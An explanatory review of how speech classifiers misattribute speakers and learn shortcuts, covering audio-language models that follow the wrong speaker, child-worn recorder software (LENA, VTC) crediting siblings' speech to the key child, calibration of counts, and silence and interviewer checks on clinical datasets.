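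A detector that follows whoever speaks most also fails when the target speaker is silent. If the woman leaves the kitchen and her brother keeps talking, the detector will probably mark his voice as the target.

A classifier may work well on clean speech and ignore music when the target is silent. If replacing the music with anyone else's voice at the same level produces confident labels, the model has probably learned to detect speech or its qualities without learning whose speech matters. Finding no training recordings with a second voice labelled as irrelevant would support that explanation.

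### A cue that stands in for the label

Adding second voices to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tell speakers apart. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies voice assistants that mistake a bystander's remark for part of the user's request. If a user asks whether to order the new pasta and a friend says to get the usual, the assistant may treat this as one person changing their mind.

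When the researchers trained a model on such interruptions, it learned to handle them, but it tended to rely on the wording instead of the change of voice. They tested for this with pairs of recordings that had identical words, spoken by two people in one recording and by a single person in the other. A model that responds the same way to both is not using the voices.

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of what the label means. An interviewer's voice, for instance, can become a shortcut for a diagnosis. A second voice causes errors whenever it changes the shortcut feature or produces a similar one, even if the second speaker doesn't belong to the target class.

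In *The Impact of Background Speech on Interruption Detection in Collaborative Groups*, Bradford, Krishnaswamy and Blanchard (2025) measured how badly interruption detection can fail when it treats any overlapping speech as an interruption, which is a common approach. They wanted to detect interruptions among students working in small groups, so that a teacher could see which groups were struggling. The approach often works for one conversation, but in a classroom, students at different tables constantly speak at the same time without interrupting each other.

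The researchers used recordings of ten groups of three people solving a puzzle with blocks and a scale. Human annotators had marked when each person spoke and which remarks were interruptions. The overlap rule labelled an utterance an interruption if it overlapped with one that had started earlier.

The rule had an F1 score of 0.819 with one group at a time. When the researchers lined up all ten groups as if they were working in the same room, the score fell to 0.524, below the 0.567 for random guessing on the same utterances. The rule was already worse than guessing with two other groups present, because it labelled almost every utterance as an interruption.

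The rule used the times that human annotators had marked in the separate recordings, so it had an accurate record of when everyone spoke, and poor audio can't explain this failure. Overlapping speech no longer indicated an interruption as it had within a single conversation. Even there the cue was imperfect, since 103 interruptions involved no overlap, such as when someone cut in while another person paused mid-sentence.

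Bradford and colleagues also trained a model on the words and sound of each segment. It scored 0.819 on clean recordings, the same as the overlap rule, but still scored 0.751 when they mixed the audio of all ten groups. Most of the loss came from the program that divides the recording into utterances. The mixed audio had so few silences that the average segment grew from 4.3 to 12.5 seconds. When the researchers kept the divisions from the clean recordings, the model scored 0.792 on the noisy audio.

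The trained model therefore depended much less on overlap, but this doesn't show that a model trained only on clean speech would do as well. When the researchers repeated their whole method on the noisy recordings, the most useful features changed. Median loudness mattered most on clean audio, while the range of loudness and variation in the length of voiced sounds became more important on noisy audio with the clean divisions. The classroom was also simulated by combining recordings of groups that had worked separately.

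These false alarms are misattributions, because speech at one table produces a finding about another. But the people whose speech causes the false alarm don't need to be interrupting anyone. A test that only compares second voices from different classes could miss this cause, because both voices might change the result equally.

The tester can check whether a suspected cue explains the error by changing that cue without adding a voice. If a depression screen rates a woman as healthier when her brother talks during her pauses, the tester could shorten the pauses in her clean recording by the same amount. If the score changes as much as it did with his voice, pause length is a likely explanation. A much smaller change would suggest that the screen is also using the sound of his voice.

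### The model does not select the requested speaker

Some systems are given an enrolment sample or a written question that specifies which person to follow, and still report on someone else. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tested this with three audio-language models. Each 33.5-second recording contained six people reading in turn, with silence between them. The models had to describe what one of the six was talking about.

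The models described the requested speaker on 6 to 16% of trials, less often than the 16.7% expected from guessing. The speakers never talked over each other, so masking can't explain the result. The models only had to select the right part of the recording.

Das used a program to match each description to one of the six readings, and counted any description it couldn't match as wrong. The models could therefore score below chance without systematically avoiding the right person. For one model, Ultravox, the program couldn't match 40% of the descriptions, matched 8% to the requested speaker, and matched 52% to one of the other five people. Only that 52% are clear misattributions, but the accuracy figure includes both kinds of error.

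Das then changed which part of the recording the models used. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Das selected 100 heads in each model, fewer than a tenth of the total. Das added a constant to their attention scores for the requested speaker's part of the recording and subtracted the same constant from their scores for the other five parts, so the heads gave those parts less attention. This required no further training.

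With this change, the models described the chosen speaker in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials, so they must have had enough information to describe each reading, and their main problem was selecting the right one. With random sets of 100 heads from the same layers, Ultravox described the chosen speaker in 0.7% to 66.3% of trials. The choice of heads therefore mattered, although some random sets also had a large effect.

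The experiment doesn't show that the models could recognise the speakers' voices, because Das gave the selected heads the exact position of the right passage, so the models no longer had to find it. Heads chosen using only a text version of the task, with six passages, also worked on 80.8 to 95.0% of trials. This suggests that many of the heads select passages in general rather than recognise voices.

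The change was also less precise than its success rate suggests. In Ultravox, at the lowest strength that gave nearly the full effect, only about 17% of the extra attention to the chosen speaker was taken from the other five speakers. The rest came from the written prompt and from a position at the start of the input that carries no information about the recording. Das also ran compressed versions of older models, and the models' 30-second limit cut off most of the sixth speaker's reading.

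Stronger models do better, but they can still rely on the words to decide who is speaking. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, tested 20 models on real conversations with an average of four speakers. Some questions asked which of several remarks came from the same speaker as a given remark. For each of these questions, the researchers made a second version of the recording that kept the words of one remark but changed the speaker's voice, so the correct answer changed.

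On the original recordings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview answered 96.2% of these questions correctly, but it got both versions right only 47.6% of the time. A model that uses only the words gives the same answer to both versions, so it must get one of them wrong. Guessing would get both right 4% of the time, so Gemini was using the voices to some extent, but its score on the original recordings greatly overstated how well it did this. Qwen3-Omni, an open model, fell from 59.5% to 8.6%.

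An enrolment sample doesn't guarantee that a program will pick the right speaker either. *Target Confusion in End-to-end Speaker Extraction* (2022) looks at cases in which a program extracted the other person's speech despite having a sample of the target's voice. In the embeddings of one speaker recognition network, 99.7% of all the samples were closer to the right person than to the interfering speaker, which is evidence against unrepresentative samples as the explanation.

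The embeddings inside the extraction program were less reliable. In more than 45% of the cases where the program followed the wrong person, its embedding of the sample was closer to the interfering speaker. The sample contained the information needed to tell the two people apart, but the program did not preserve it well enough. Telling speakers apart is harder when their voices are similar, as when siblings talk near a child-worn recorder.

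A tester can check for a selection failure by keeping the recording the same and changing only the requested speaker. A system that selects correctly should change its answer to match each speaker. If it gives the same answer for every speaker, the request isn't affecting its output. If it answers correctly once the tester removes everyone else's speech, it can analyse the right speaker but can't find them in the mixture. This test doesn't work on a screen that takes neither an enrolment sample nor a prompt, because the tester can't specify a speaker.

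## Child-worn recorders that credit one child with another's speech

Most of the errors described so far come from mixtures that researchers made. Recorders that young children wear all day give a rare measurement of misattribution in ordinary use, because siblings talk near the microphone and human annotators have labelled parts of the recordings. Researchers use these recorders to study how much a child talks and how much speech the child hears. The software labels each stretch of speech as the key child (the wearer), another child, a woman or a man. If it labels a sister's remark as the key child's, the remark adds to the key child's total.

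### How the software labels a voice

LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) is the most widely used system. *From data to discovery*, a review of the technology, describes a small recorder with a single microphone that sits in a chest pocket of specially made clothes and can record for up to 16 hours. LENA's software describes the sound with 36 cepstral coefficients and compares them with a statistical model of each class, such as "key child", "noise" or "silence". It gives each segment the label that fits best. When people talk at once, the software can put the segment in a separate "overlap" class and credit neither speaker.

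The Voice Type Classifier (VTC), released as free software in 2020, uses a neural network. According to *ChildLens*, a study that tested it on video recordings, VTC processes two seconds of audio at a time and gives each class a separate score between 0 and 1. This lets VTC report two people talking at once, but one child's voice can also trigger both the label for the child wearing the recorder and the label for other children. The ACLEW (Analyzing Child Language Experiences around the World) tools use VTC as their first step.

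LENA and ACLEW then count the key child's speech-like sounds, along with a conversational turn whenever the key child and an adult speak within five seconds of each other. If the software labels a sibling as the key child and their mother answers the sibling, it counts a conversational turn in which the key child took no part.

Neither system takes an enrolment sample, so the software has to work out from the sound alone which child is wearing the recorder. Loudness helps, because the wearer is usually closest to the microphone, but a sibling who leans in is close too. Other children's voices also share many acoustic properties with the wearer's (Charlot, Kunze and colleagues, 2025, *BabyHuBERT*).

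VanDam and Silbert (2016), in *Fidelity of Automatic Speech Processing for Adult and Child Talker Classifications*, found that a few simple rules could predict most of LENA's labels. They used 2,340 segments from 26 families that LENA had labelled as the key child, a woman or a man. If the highest pitch in a segment was at least 399 Hz, the rules predicted "child". If it was between 251 and 399 Hz, they predicted "child" for segments shorter than 595 milliseconds and "mother" for longer ones. With one further rule for lower voices, the predictions differed from LENA's labels on about 12% of segments. Rules like these can separate a toddler from her mother, but they would also label a sister of similar age "child".

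VanDam and Silbert also had 23 people listen to the segments and label each one "child", "mother", "father" or "other". There was no separate label for a sibling, so a listener who heard one in a short clip would probably have chosen "child", and the study would have counted LENA's label as correct.

Imbalanced training data may add to the problem. Kunze, Métais and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables*, describe a training collection with 158 hours of speech from key children and less than 12 hours from other children. They tried using the rare classes more often in training and the common ones less often, but neither change improved the results.

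### The accuracy record

Studies of these tools usually report recall, the share of a speaker's speech that gets the right label, and precision, the share of segments with a given label that are labelled correctly. Cristia, Bulgarelli and Bergelson (2020), in *Accuracy of the Language Environment Analysis System Segmentation and Metrics*, reviewed 33 studies that compared LENA with human annotators. Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings*, report that the review found average precision of 59% and average recall of 64%, with recall ranging from 11% to 80%.

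The review itself reports an average recall of 59% and an average precision of 68%, or 62% and 64% when studies with more audio are given more weight. The later summary seems to have swapped the two measures. Recall in the review's table ranges from 11% to 86%. The lowest value came from seven autistic teenagers, while LENA's developers had trained LENA on children no older than three and a half.

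It is hard to learn much about siblings from these averages. Only 12 of the studies contributed to the recall figure and 13 to the precision figure, and some of them merged the key child and other children into a single "child" class. After merging, a brother's speech labelled as his sister's counts as correct. Cristia and colleagues warn that users may not realise they can't expect the same accuracy where many other children are present.

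Lavechin, Hamrick and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Biases of the LENA and ACLEW Algorithms*, kept the classes separate. They studied 50 children whose average age was just under two: ten with no known risk of language delay, ten with each of three genetic syndromes, and ten siblings of autistic children. An annotator labelled fifteen random two-minute clips from each child's day. The table gives the results as percentages of the speech time the annotator found.

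| Result | LENA | ACLEW |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of speaker | 45.3 | 69.4 |
| Miss (no speech detected) | 40.7 | 15.3 |
| Confusion (wrong type of speaker) | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| False alarm (speech detected where there was none) | 26.6 | 98.8 |

The first three rows add up to 100%, which excludes false alarms. ACLEW's false-alarm figure means that the amount of non-speech it labelled as speech almost equalled the amount of real speech. A few recordings dominated by other sounds raised this average. In these, ACLEW labelled television speech as adults talking. Neither tool's rate of misses or correct labels differed significantly between the five groups of children.

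The two tools have similar confusion rates overall, but ACLEW labelled 18.5% of other children's speech as the key child's, compared with 5.3% for LENA. LENA made this error less often partly because it gave no usable speaker label to 49% of other children's speech. The researchers counted that unlabelled speech as silence.

A single accuracy score can hide the effect of siblings. Peurey and colleagues found that VTC's F1 score for the key child was 60% for 18 children with siblings and 62% for 20 children without, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the score would hardly change even if VTC did credit siblings' speech to the key child.

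A rough calculation with ACLEW's figures shows why. In Lavechin and colleagues' average recording, the key child produced 33% of the speech and other children 13.5%. ACLEW correctly labelled 61.3% of the key child's speech. For every 100 minutes of speech, the "key child" label would cover about 20 minutes of the key child and 2.5 minutes of other children. The label was correct only 52% of the time, so it would also cover about 16 minutes of other mislabelled audio. Removing the 2.5 minutes of other children's speech would raise the F1 score by only about two points, the difference Peurey and colleagues found.

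### Newer models and "other children"

The newest models have improved most at recognising other children's speech. Charlot and colleagues first trained a network called BabyHuBERT without labels on 13,164 hours of child-worn recordings in more than 40 languages, then trained it to recognise the four types of speaker. The table compares F1 scores on the same test recordings, including the scores of the second human annotator mentioned earlier.

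| Source of the labels | Key child | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| LENA | 54.9 | 28.5 |
| Original VTC | 68.2 | 30.5 |
| VTC with Whisper | 68.4 | 20.6 |
| BabyHuBERT | 67.1 | 56.1 |
| Second human annotator | 79.7 | 60.4 |

For other children, BabyHuBERT comes close to the human annotator, but for the key child it is no better than the original VTC. The version that Kunze and colleagues built on Whisper did worse on other children than the original VTC. They suggest this is because Whisper's training data contained little speech from children and because other children are often far from the microphone.

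The kind of recordings used in the first stage of training seems to matter more than the size of the network. A large HuBERT model first trained on clean adult speech averaged 27.7 for other children after the same second stage. BabyHuBERT, a smaller network, averaged 46.9 over repeated training runs. The 56.1 in the table is from its best run.

VTC 2.0 is built on BabyHuBERT, and the project's *Version History* lists a 21-point gain over the first version for other children. Sheth and colleagues measured an F1 score of 50.9 for VTC 2.0 on other children. When they retrained the same design on their own collection of 27 datasets, the score for the key child rose from 70.0 to 73.4, but the score for other children fell to 34.2. A developer who checked only the key child's score would have considered the new model better.

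These F1 scores don't separate misses from misattributions. Missing a sibling's remark lowers only the sibling's total, but crediting it to the key child also raises the key child's total.

### When errors cancel out in the total

Suppose the key child and a sibling each produce 100 utterances in an afternoon. The software catches 80% of the key child's utterances and credits 20% of the sibling's to the key child. The key child's count is:

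0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100

The count of 100 matches the key child's true total, although it leaves out 20 of the key child's utterances and includes 20 of the sibling's. If the sibling is away the next afternoon and the key child talks exactly as much, the count falls to 80. A researcher comparing the two afternoons would conclude that having a sibling around makes the child talk 25% more.

The same errors can produce a correlation between two children whose speech is unrelated. Suppose the amounts they say vary independently and by equal amounts from hour to hour, and the software makes the same errors in both directions. When either child talks more, both counts rise. The correlation between the counts is:

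(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.47

The true correlation is 0. Random errors would lower the 0.47 somewhat, but more recordings would not bring it down to 0.

Comparing each count with human labels might not reveal the problem. In Lavechin and colleagues' study, the count of the key child's speech-like sounds correlated with the human count at 0.83 for LENA and 0.88 for ACLEW. Those correlations are high enough for many purposes, but two counts can each correlate strongly with human counts and still be falsely correlated with each other.

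### The false correlation in real recordings

Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2026), in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, found this pattern in recordings of mostly English-speaking families. They divided 27.6 hours of human-labelled audio into 6,638 clips of 15 seconds. For each clip, they counted the key child's and other children's vocalizations as identified by human annotators, LENA and VTC.

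| Source of the labels | Correlation between key-child and other-child counts |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | −0.01 |
| LENA | 0.07 |
| VTC | 0.39 |

The correlation for the human labels is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three rows describe the same clips, so the differences must come from the labels. VTC's larger correlation also fits the fact that it confuses speakers more often. Human annotators make mistakes too, such as attributing any loud child's voice to the key child, but their counts agreed much better with each other than with either tool's.

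Gautheron and colleagues then used both tools on 1,401 recordings of about eight hours each, from 217 children, to estimate how siblings affect what a child hears. By both tools' uncorrected counts, children without siblings heard about 40% less speech from other children than those with siblings did. The researchers considered this difference implausibly small, because siblings should be by far the main source of other children's speech in these families. After they corrected for the tools' errors, the difference was about 67%.

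The two-child example shows how mislabeling can understate the difference between only children and children with siblings. If the software labels 20% of the key child's 100 utterances "other child", it reports 20 utterances from other children in a home with no other children. With a sibling present, it attributes 80 of the sibling's utterances and 20 of the key child's to other children, for a total of 100. The only child hears 100% less speech from other children, but the software's count is only 80% lower.

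LENA and VTC agreed on the 40%, but their agreement is weak evidence if both tools confuse the same voices. The human labels cover too little of the audio to confirm the 67% directly, so the evidence for it is its plausibility and tests of the correction method.

Before the correction, LENA's counts indicated that children with siblings heard less speech from adults, while VTC's were compatible with no difference. After the correction, both indicated a reduction of about 20%. A likely reason is that the software labels some siblings as women, which adds false adult speech in the homes where there is less real adult speech. In Lavechin and colleagues' test, ACLEW labelled 19.8% of other children's speech as women's.

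### Calibrating the counts

The correction, called calibration, uses the tool's known error rates to estimate how much each person really said. If v_i is the true number of vocalizations from speaker type i, and λ_ij is the average number of vocalizations that the software credits to type j for each one from type i, then:

expected count for type j = Σ_i λ_ij × v_i

In the two-child example, let k be the key child's true count and s the sibling's. On the afternoon without the sibling, the software reports 80 utterances for "key child" and 20 for "other child", so:

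0.8k + 0.2s = 80
0.2k + 0.8s = 20

The solution, k = 100 and s = 0, is correct. The calculation recovers the totals but doesn't identify which utterances were mislabeled, so calibration can't correct the labels in a transcript or a single clip.

Real error rates are uncertain and vary between recordings, so Gautheron and colleagues estimated a range of rates from the clips with both human and automatic labels. They combined these rates with a model of how much children talk, which included the child's age, number of siblings and adult speech. They then used a Bayesian method to find which true counts and effects were compatible with the automatic counts. The resulting estimates have wider margins of error than the uncorrected ones, because several sets of true counts could have produced the same automatic counts.

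Consistent errors are easier to correct than variable ones, even if they are larger. If a tool always detects half of a child's utterances, doubling its count gives the right total. If its detection rate varies unpredictably between 50% and 70%, no single multiplier will correct every recording. LENA's detection rates varied more between recordings than VTC's, which makes LENA harder to calibrate even though it confuses speakers less often.

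Calibration brought counts of women's speech much closer to estimates from the human labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.85 for VTC and from 0.02 to 0.81 for LENA. Counts for the key child and for men also improved significantly with both tools, but the researchers report no such improvement for other children.

Both tools found that children talk more in recordings where adults talk more, but they disagreed about the size of the link, even after calibration. The amounts of adult and child speech come from the same labels, which makes it harder to separate a real link from one that labelling errors created. Those errors can't change a child's age or number of siblings, which researchers know independently of the software.

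Gautheron and colleagues conclude that the tools differ in ways their model leaves out. For example, the model assumes that each speaker's contribution adds to the counts. That may be wrong when people talk at once, and LENA and VTC treat overlapping speech differently. These differences matter for research on language development. Peurey and colleagues cite a study of 1,001 children and more than 40,000 hours of audio that found a significant association between adult speech and how much children vocalized. Gautheron and colleagues point out that confusion between speakers could contribute to such an association.

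Researchers who don't need corrected estimates can use a simulation to check whether errors alone could explain a finding. They simulate families in which siblings have no effect on how much the key child talks, apply the tool's error rates to the true counts, and run their usual analysis. If the analysis finds an effect of siblings, the same finding in real data is weak evidence of a real effect. Gautheron and colleagues provide a software package for this, with error rates for LENA and the original VTC.

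Those rates come from urban, English-speaking families and may not apply elsewhere. Estimating new ones takes a lot of work. The researchers used about 28 hours of labelled audio, and in early trials the calibration model did not reach a stable solution with less. Four teams had needed three years to label 20 of those hours. The rates also may not apply to VTC 2.0. Researchers can reuse the human labels, but they have to run the new version on the same clips and estimate its error rates before they can correct its counts.

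## Checking whether the model learned the room or the interviewer

Child-worn recorders confuse voices while families are using them, but a classifier can also go wrong earlier, during training. If the recordings from one class share a background or an interviewer's habits that the other recordings lack, the classifier can use these as a shortcut to predict the label.

Suppose researchers record depressed patients in a clinic with a humming air vent, and people without depression in a quiet office. A network can label nearly all of these recordings correctly by detecting the hum. If the test recordings come from the same two rooms, it will do well on them. But when the woman records her answer in her kitchen, the hum of her fridge may make the network more likely to label her as depressed.

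ASVspoof 2019, a popular collection of real and synthetic speech, contained a shortcut of this kind. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the real recordings began and ended with longer silences than the synthetic ones. A model that measured only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance, and trimming the silences substantially changed the error rates of trained detectors.

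### Why added noise may not reveal the shortcut

Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, deliberately built a shortcut into their training data. They paired each of four emotions from IEMOCAP with its own background noise (kitchen, park, meeting or cafeteria) and trained a classifier on these recordings at an SNR of 10 dB.

The classifier scored 94.4% on test recordings with the same pairing of emotion and background, but only 28.2% on the clean versions of those recordings, where guessing would give 25%. The same kind of classifier, trained and tested on clean speech, scored 59.3%. A tester with only the noisy recordings would have reported that the classifier was excellent at recognizing emotion and resistant to noise. The classifier's higher score in noise is a warning sign, because cafeteria noise can't add information about how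 a speaker feels.

Another reason the mixing test described earlier can miss a learned background is that the clinic's hum is in both the clean recording and its noisy copy. If the hum is still detectable under the added sound, the classifier gives the same label and passes. If the added sound covers the hum, accuracy falls, which looks like ordinary sensitivity to noise.

### The checks, step by step

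A more direct approach is to remove the speech that should carry the evidence and find out how well the pipeline still works.

1. Divide the speakers, not the recordings, into training and test groups, so that nobody is in both.
2. Calculate a trivial baseline on the test group. Score a program that always gives the more common label, score a coin toss by the same measure, and keep the higher result.
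3. Train and test on silence only. Delete the detected speech with a margin on each side, and do this before the audio reaches the encoder, because the embedding of a pause also contains information about nearby speech. Use the same amount of silence from each recording, since long pauses can be a real symptom.
4. Train and test on the first second only. Count how many of these clips contain the target speaker's voice.
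5. Train and test on the interviewer only.
6. Train and test on the target speaker only, then on the full recordings.
7. Repeat everything with different divisions of the speakers and different random seeds, and compare each result with the baseline.

The interviewer's audio also contains the sound of the room, so only the amount by which the interviewer-only score exceeds the silence-only score is evidence about the interviewer.

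Training a new classifier on silence shows whether the dataset contains a shortcut. Running a finished product on the silent audio, without retraining it, shows whether that product responds to the background. The correct output is "no result", as in the other rows with a silent target speaker.

### Rooms, devices and file formats

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a version of wav2vec 2.0 on only the silent parts of the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. The model identified the patients with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the full recordings.

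After the researchers reduced the steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and 82% on full recordings. On a Mandarin collection, accuracy on silence was only 57.3%. Always answering "healthy" would score about 59% across that whole collection, so this result gives no sign of a shortcut.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. In the Pitt corpus, it predicted the participant's diagnosis from the interviewer's voice with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for Mandarin. This test is a useful addition to the list above because the interviewer doesn't have the patient's disease but was recorded in the same room with the same recorder.

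*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* (2024) looked for the causes in ADReSSo, a cleaned-up selection from the Pitt corpus, and in a Chilean dataset. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Models that received no speech averaged 0.66 on ADReSSo and 0.75 on the Chilean data over 50 random seeds.

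In the Chilean dataset, 16 of 21 patients' recordings had a low sampling rate, compared with two of 18 healthy people's. Ten of the healthy people's files used a compression format that none of the patients' files used. Converting every file to the lowest sampling rate didn't solve the problem, probably because devices that recorded at different rates also differed in other ways. In ADReSSo, 16 healthy people's files had a constant bit rate while all the other files had a variable one, and the two kinds of file differed in their background noise.

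Even if a classifier scores near the baseline on silence alone, differences in recording conditions may still affect its score on the full recordings. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* notes that differences between devices may be easier to detect in speech than in silence. For example, a microphone that dulls high frequencies changes the recorded sound of an "s" much more than that of a quiet room.

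### Five clinical datasets

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran the silence and first-second checks on five datasets with three feature sets: eGeMAPS, the much larger ComParE (6,373 measurements), and wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. Each time, they trained the same type of classifier on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest. They scored it by weighted F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size.

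The table gives the results for wav2vec 2.0 without noise reduction. The baselines assume that each test group had the same balance of speakers as its dataset.

| Dataset | What the classifier had to detect | First second | Silence | Full recording | Trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DAIC-WOZ, extended version | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
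| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | Unknown |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence frequently did as well as full audio or better, but this depends heavily on the dataset. On UCLASS, silence scored higher than full audio with all three feature sets. That is expected, because everyone in UCLASS stutters and the task was to identify the recording site. On the four datasets with a diagnosis to predict, silence scored higher in four of 12 comparisons (three of them on TORGO), tied in one and scored lower in seven.

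#### The depression scores

The extended DAIC-WOZ dataset has 209 people without depression and 66 with it. A program that always answered "not depressed" would never detect a depressed person, but its weighted F1 would still look respectable:

F1 for "not depressed" = 2 × 209 / (209 + 275) ≈ 0.864

weighted F1 = 0.864 × 209/275 + 0 × 66/275 ≈ 0.66

The three feature sets, with and without noise reduction, produced 18 scores for depression. Eight are 0.66 or lower, so those eight are no evidence that silence, the first second or even the full interview revealed anything about depression. The highest score is 0.75, from about 55 test participants.

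The classifier also scored identically on the first second and the full recording in five of six comparisons, which is odd for interviews that last several minutes. It may have given nearly the same answers both times, or the pipeline may have had a fault. Either way, the match is weak evidence that the first second is as informative as the rest.

#### Few speakers, and speech in the silence

The evidence of a shortcut is strongest for TORGO, but the dataset has only 15 speakers, so the test group had about three. The score of 0.90 presumably counts many recordings from each of them, so one speaker sitting closer to the microphone could have changed it a lot.

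Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, tested TORGO more carefully by holding out each speaker in turn. Their best model for silence classified every speaker correctly, compared with 71% when it used only speech. They also estimated a mean SNR of 2.1 dB for healthy speakers and −4.0 dB for dysarthric ones, although weaker voices could explain part of that gap. But with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings that they had not fine-tuned, accuracy on silence was only 57.8%, far from the 0.90 in the table. TORGO's recordings probably differ between the groups, but no single figure reliably measures how much.

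The results on MDVR-KCL suggest the opposite. Classifiers scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on silence, which is close to chance, and between 0.74 and 0.87 on full recordings. With the ComParE features, noise reduction raised the score on silence from 0.52 to 0.87 and lowered the score on full recordings from 0.87 to 0.73. With only about seven test speakers, these changes could be due to chance.

The first-second check also tests different things in different datasets. The first second contained no detected speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but only 10% of NeuroVoz recordings. NeuroVoz's score of 0.72 could therefore come from symptoms in the speech. When the first second of a DAIC-WOZ recording wasn't silent, the experimenter's voice was often audible.

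"Silence" may also contain speech. Jouaiti and Ma set the Silero detector to count a frame as speech only if its probability was at least 0.8, instead of the usual 0.5, so a mumbled word with a probability of 0.7 would be counted as silence. People with dysarthria or Parkinson's disease may produce more of these uncertain frames, so real symptoms could raise the silence score. But leaked speech doesn't explain every such result. In the Chilean Alzheimer's data, silence marked by a human annotator gave about the same scores as automatically detected silence.

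### A shortcut in the data may not be used

A linear model may be able to estimate the noise level from an embedding even if the classifier ignores the noise level. Researchers call such information decodable. Testing whether the classifier's output depends on the noise level requires changing the noise and keeping everything else the same.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) did this with ADReSSo, using 166 speakers for training and 71 for a final test. They trained weighted-sum classifiers on embeddings from each layer of HuBERT and then froze them. The best one used layer 12 and had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.87. The noise level was easy to decode from the embeddings of full recordings, with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

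The researchers then added noise at SNRs from 20 down to 0 dB, or echoes that took between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds to fade, and counted how many recordings changed label. The difference between noise and echo was largest for the layer 1 classifier, where artificial noise flipped 51% of full recordings and simulated echo flipped 8%. About half of the speakers had Alzheimer's disease, so roughly this many labels would flip if noise pushed everyone into the same class. Layer 1 was also not the layer that worked best.

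In a second experiment, Kopar and colleagues left the audio unchanged. They calculated the average shift that noise caused in the embeddings and added it directly to the embeddings of the original recordings. At layer 9, this flipped 42% of the labels. Subtracting the shift moved the scores the opposite way, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two effects. The change in scores therefore depends on the direction in which noise shifts the embedding, and is not just the result of general damage. The effects were similar in the 71 test speakers.

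The classifier probably hadn't learned noise as a sign of Alzheimer's disease, since the estimated SNR hardly differed between patients and healthy people in the training data. Its sensitivity seems to be the ordinary kind, in which noise changes the score through the classifier's weights. But the estimated SNR averaged more than 76 dB, which is implausibly high for tapes from the 1980s. The organisers of ADReSSo had already removed steady noise from the recordings, and the estimate may have missed the noise that remained.

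Adding echo flipped fewer labels, but the flips are better evidence of a shortcut. In the training data, the patients' recordings had less echo than the healthy people's, averaging 8.1 against 5.9 on a measure where higher means less echo. A classifier that had learned this difference should move towards "healthy" when someone adds echo. Most of the flips in recordings with speech did go from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy", but they went the other way in recordings without speech, so a shortcut doesn't fully explain the results. Echo may also have hidden some real symptoms.

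### What the interviewer's questions reveal

Developers train many depression classifiers on interviews, and some include the interviewer's words as context. In DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer is an animated character called Ellie, whom a person controls from another room. Ellie can say only 191 different things, which should make the interviews comparable.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two versions of each of two kinds of model on the transcripts, one using the participant's words and the other using Ellie's. On 35 evaluation interviews, the first kind's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.85 with the participant's words and 0.88 with Ellie's. The second kind scored 0.72 and 0.84. Always answering "not depressed" would give 0.40. Requiring both versions of the first kind to agree before labelling someone depressed raised the score to 0.90.

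A model that used only Ellie's words from the second half of the interview still scored 0.84, while using only her words from the first half gave 0.60. In the second half, Ellie asks about past mental health problems. If the participant reports a diagnosis of depression, she follows up with questions such as whether they still go to therapy. The model learned to detect these follow-up questions, which reveal how the participant answered.

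The advantage of Ellie's words is less certain on new interviews. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the held-out DAIC-WOZ test set. The first kind of model scored 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participant's. The second kind did clearly better with the participant's words, scoring 0.68 against 0.53. Scores on the evaluation interviews had been inflated for both sources, because the researchers had chosen the best settings on those same interviews.

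On ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset, the second kind of model scored 0.98 with interviewers' words and 0.79 with participants' words. The interviewers' score may reflect more than their questions, because differences in background noise could have affected the text. Watawana and colleagues had no transcripts, so they extracted the audio between the participants' turns and transcribed it with Whisper. They did the same for the extended DAIC-WOZ, where one transcript has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!" Whisper is known to produce phrases like this from silence.

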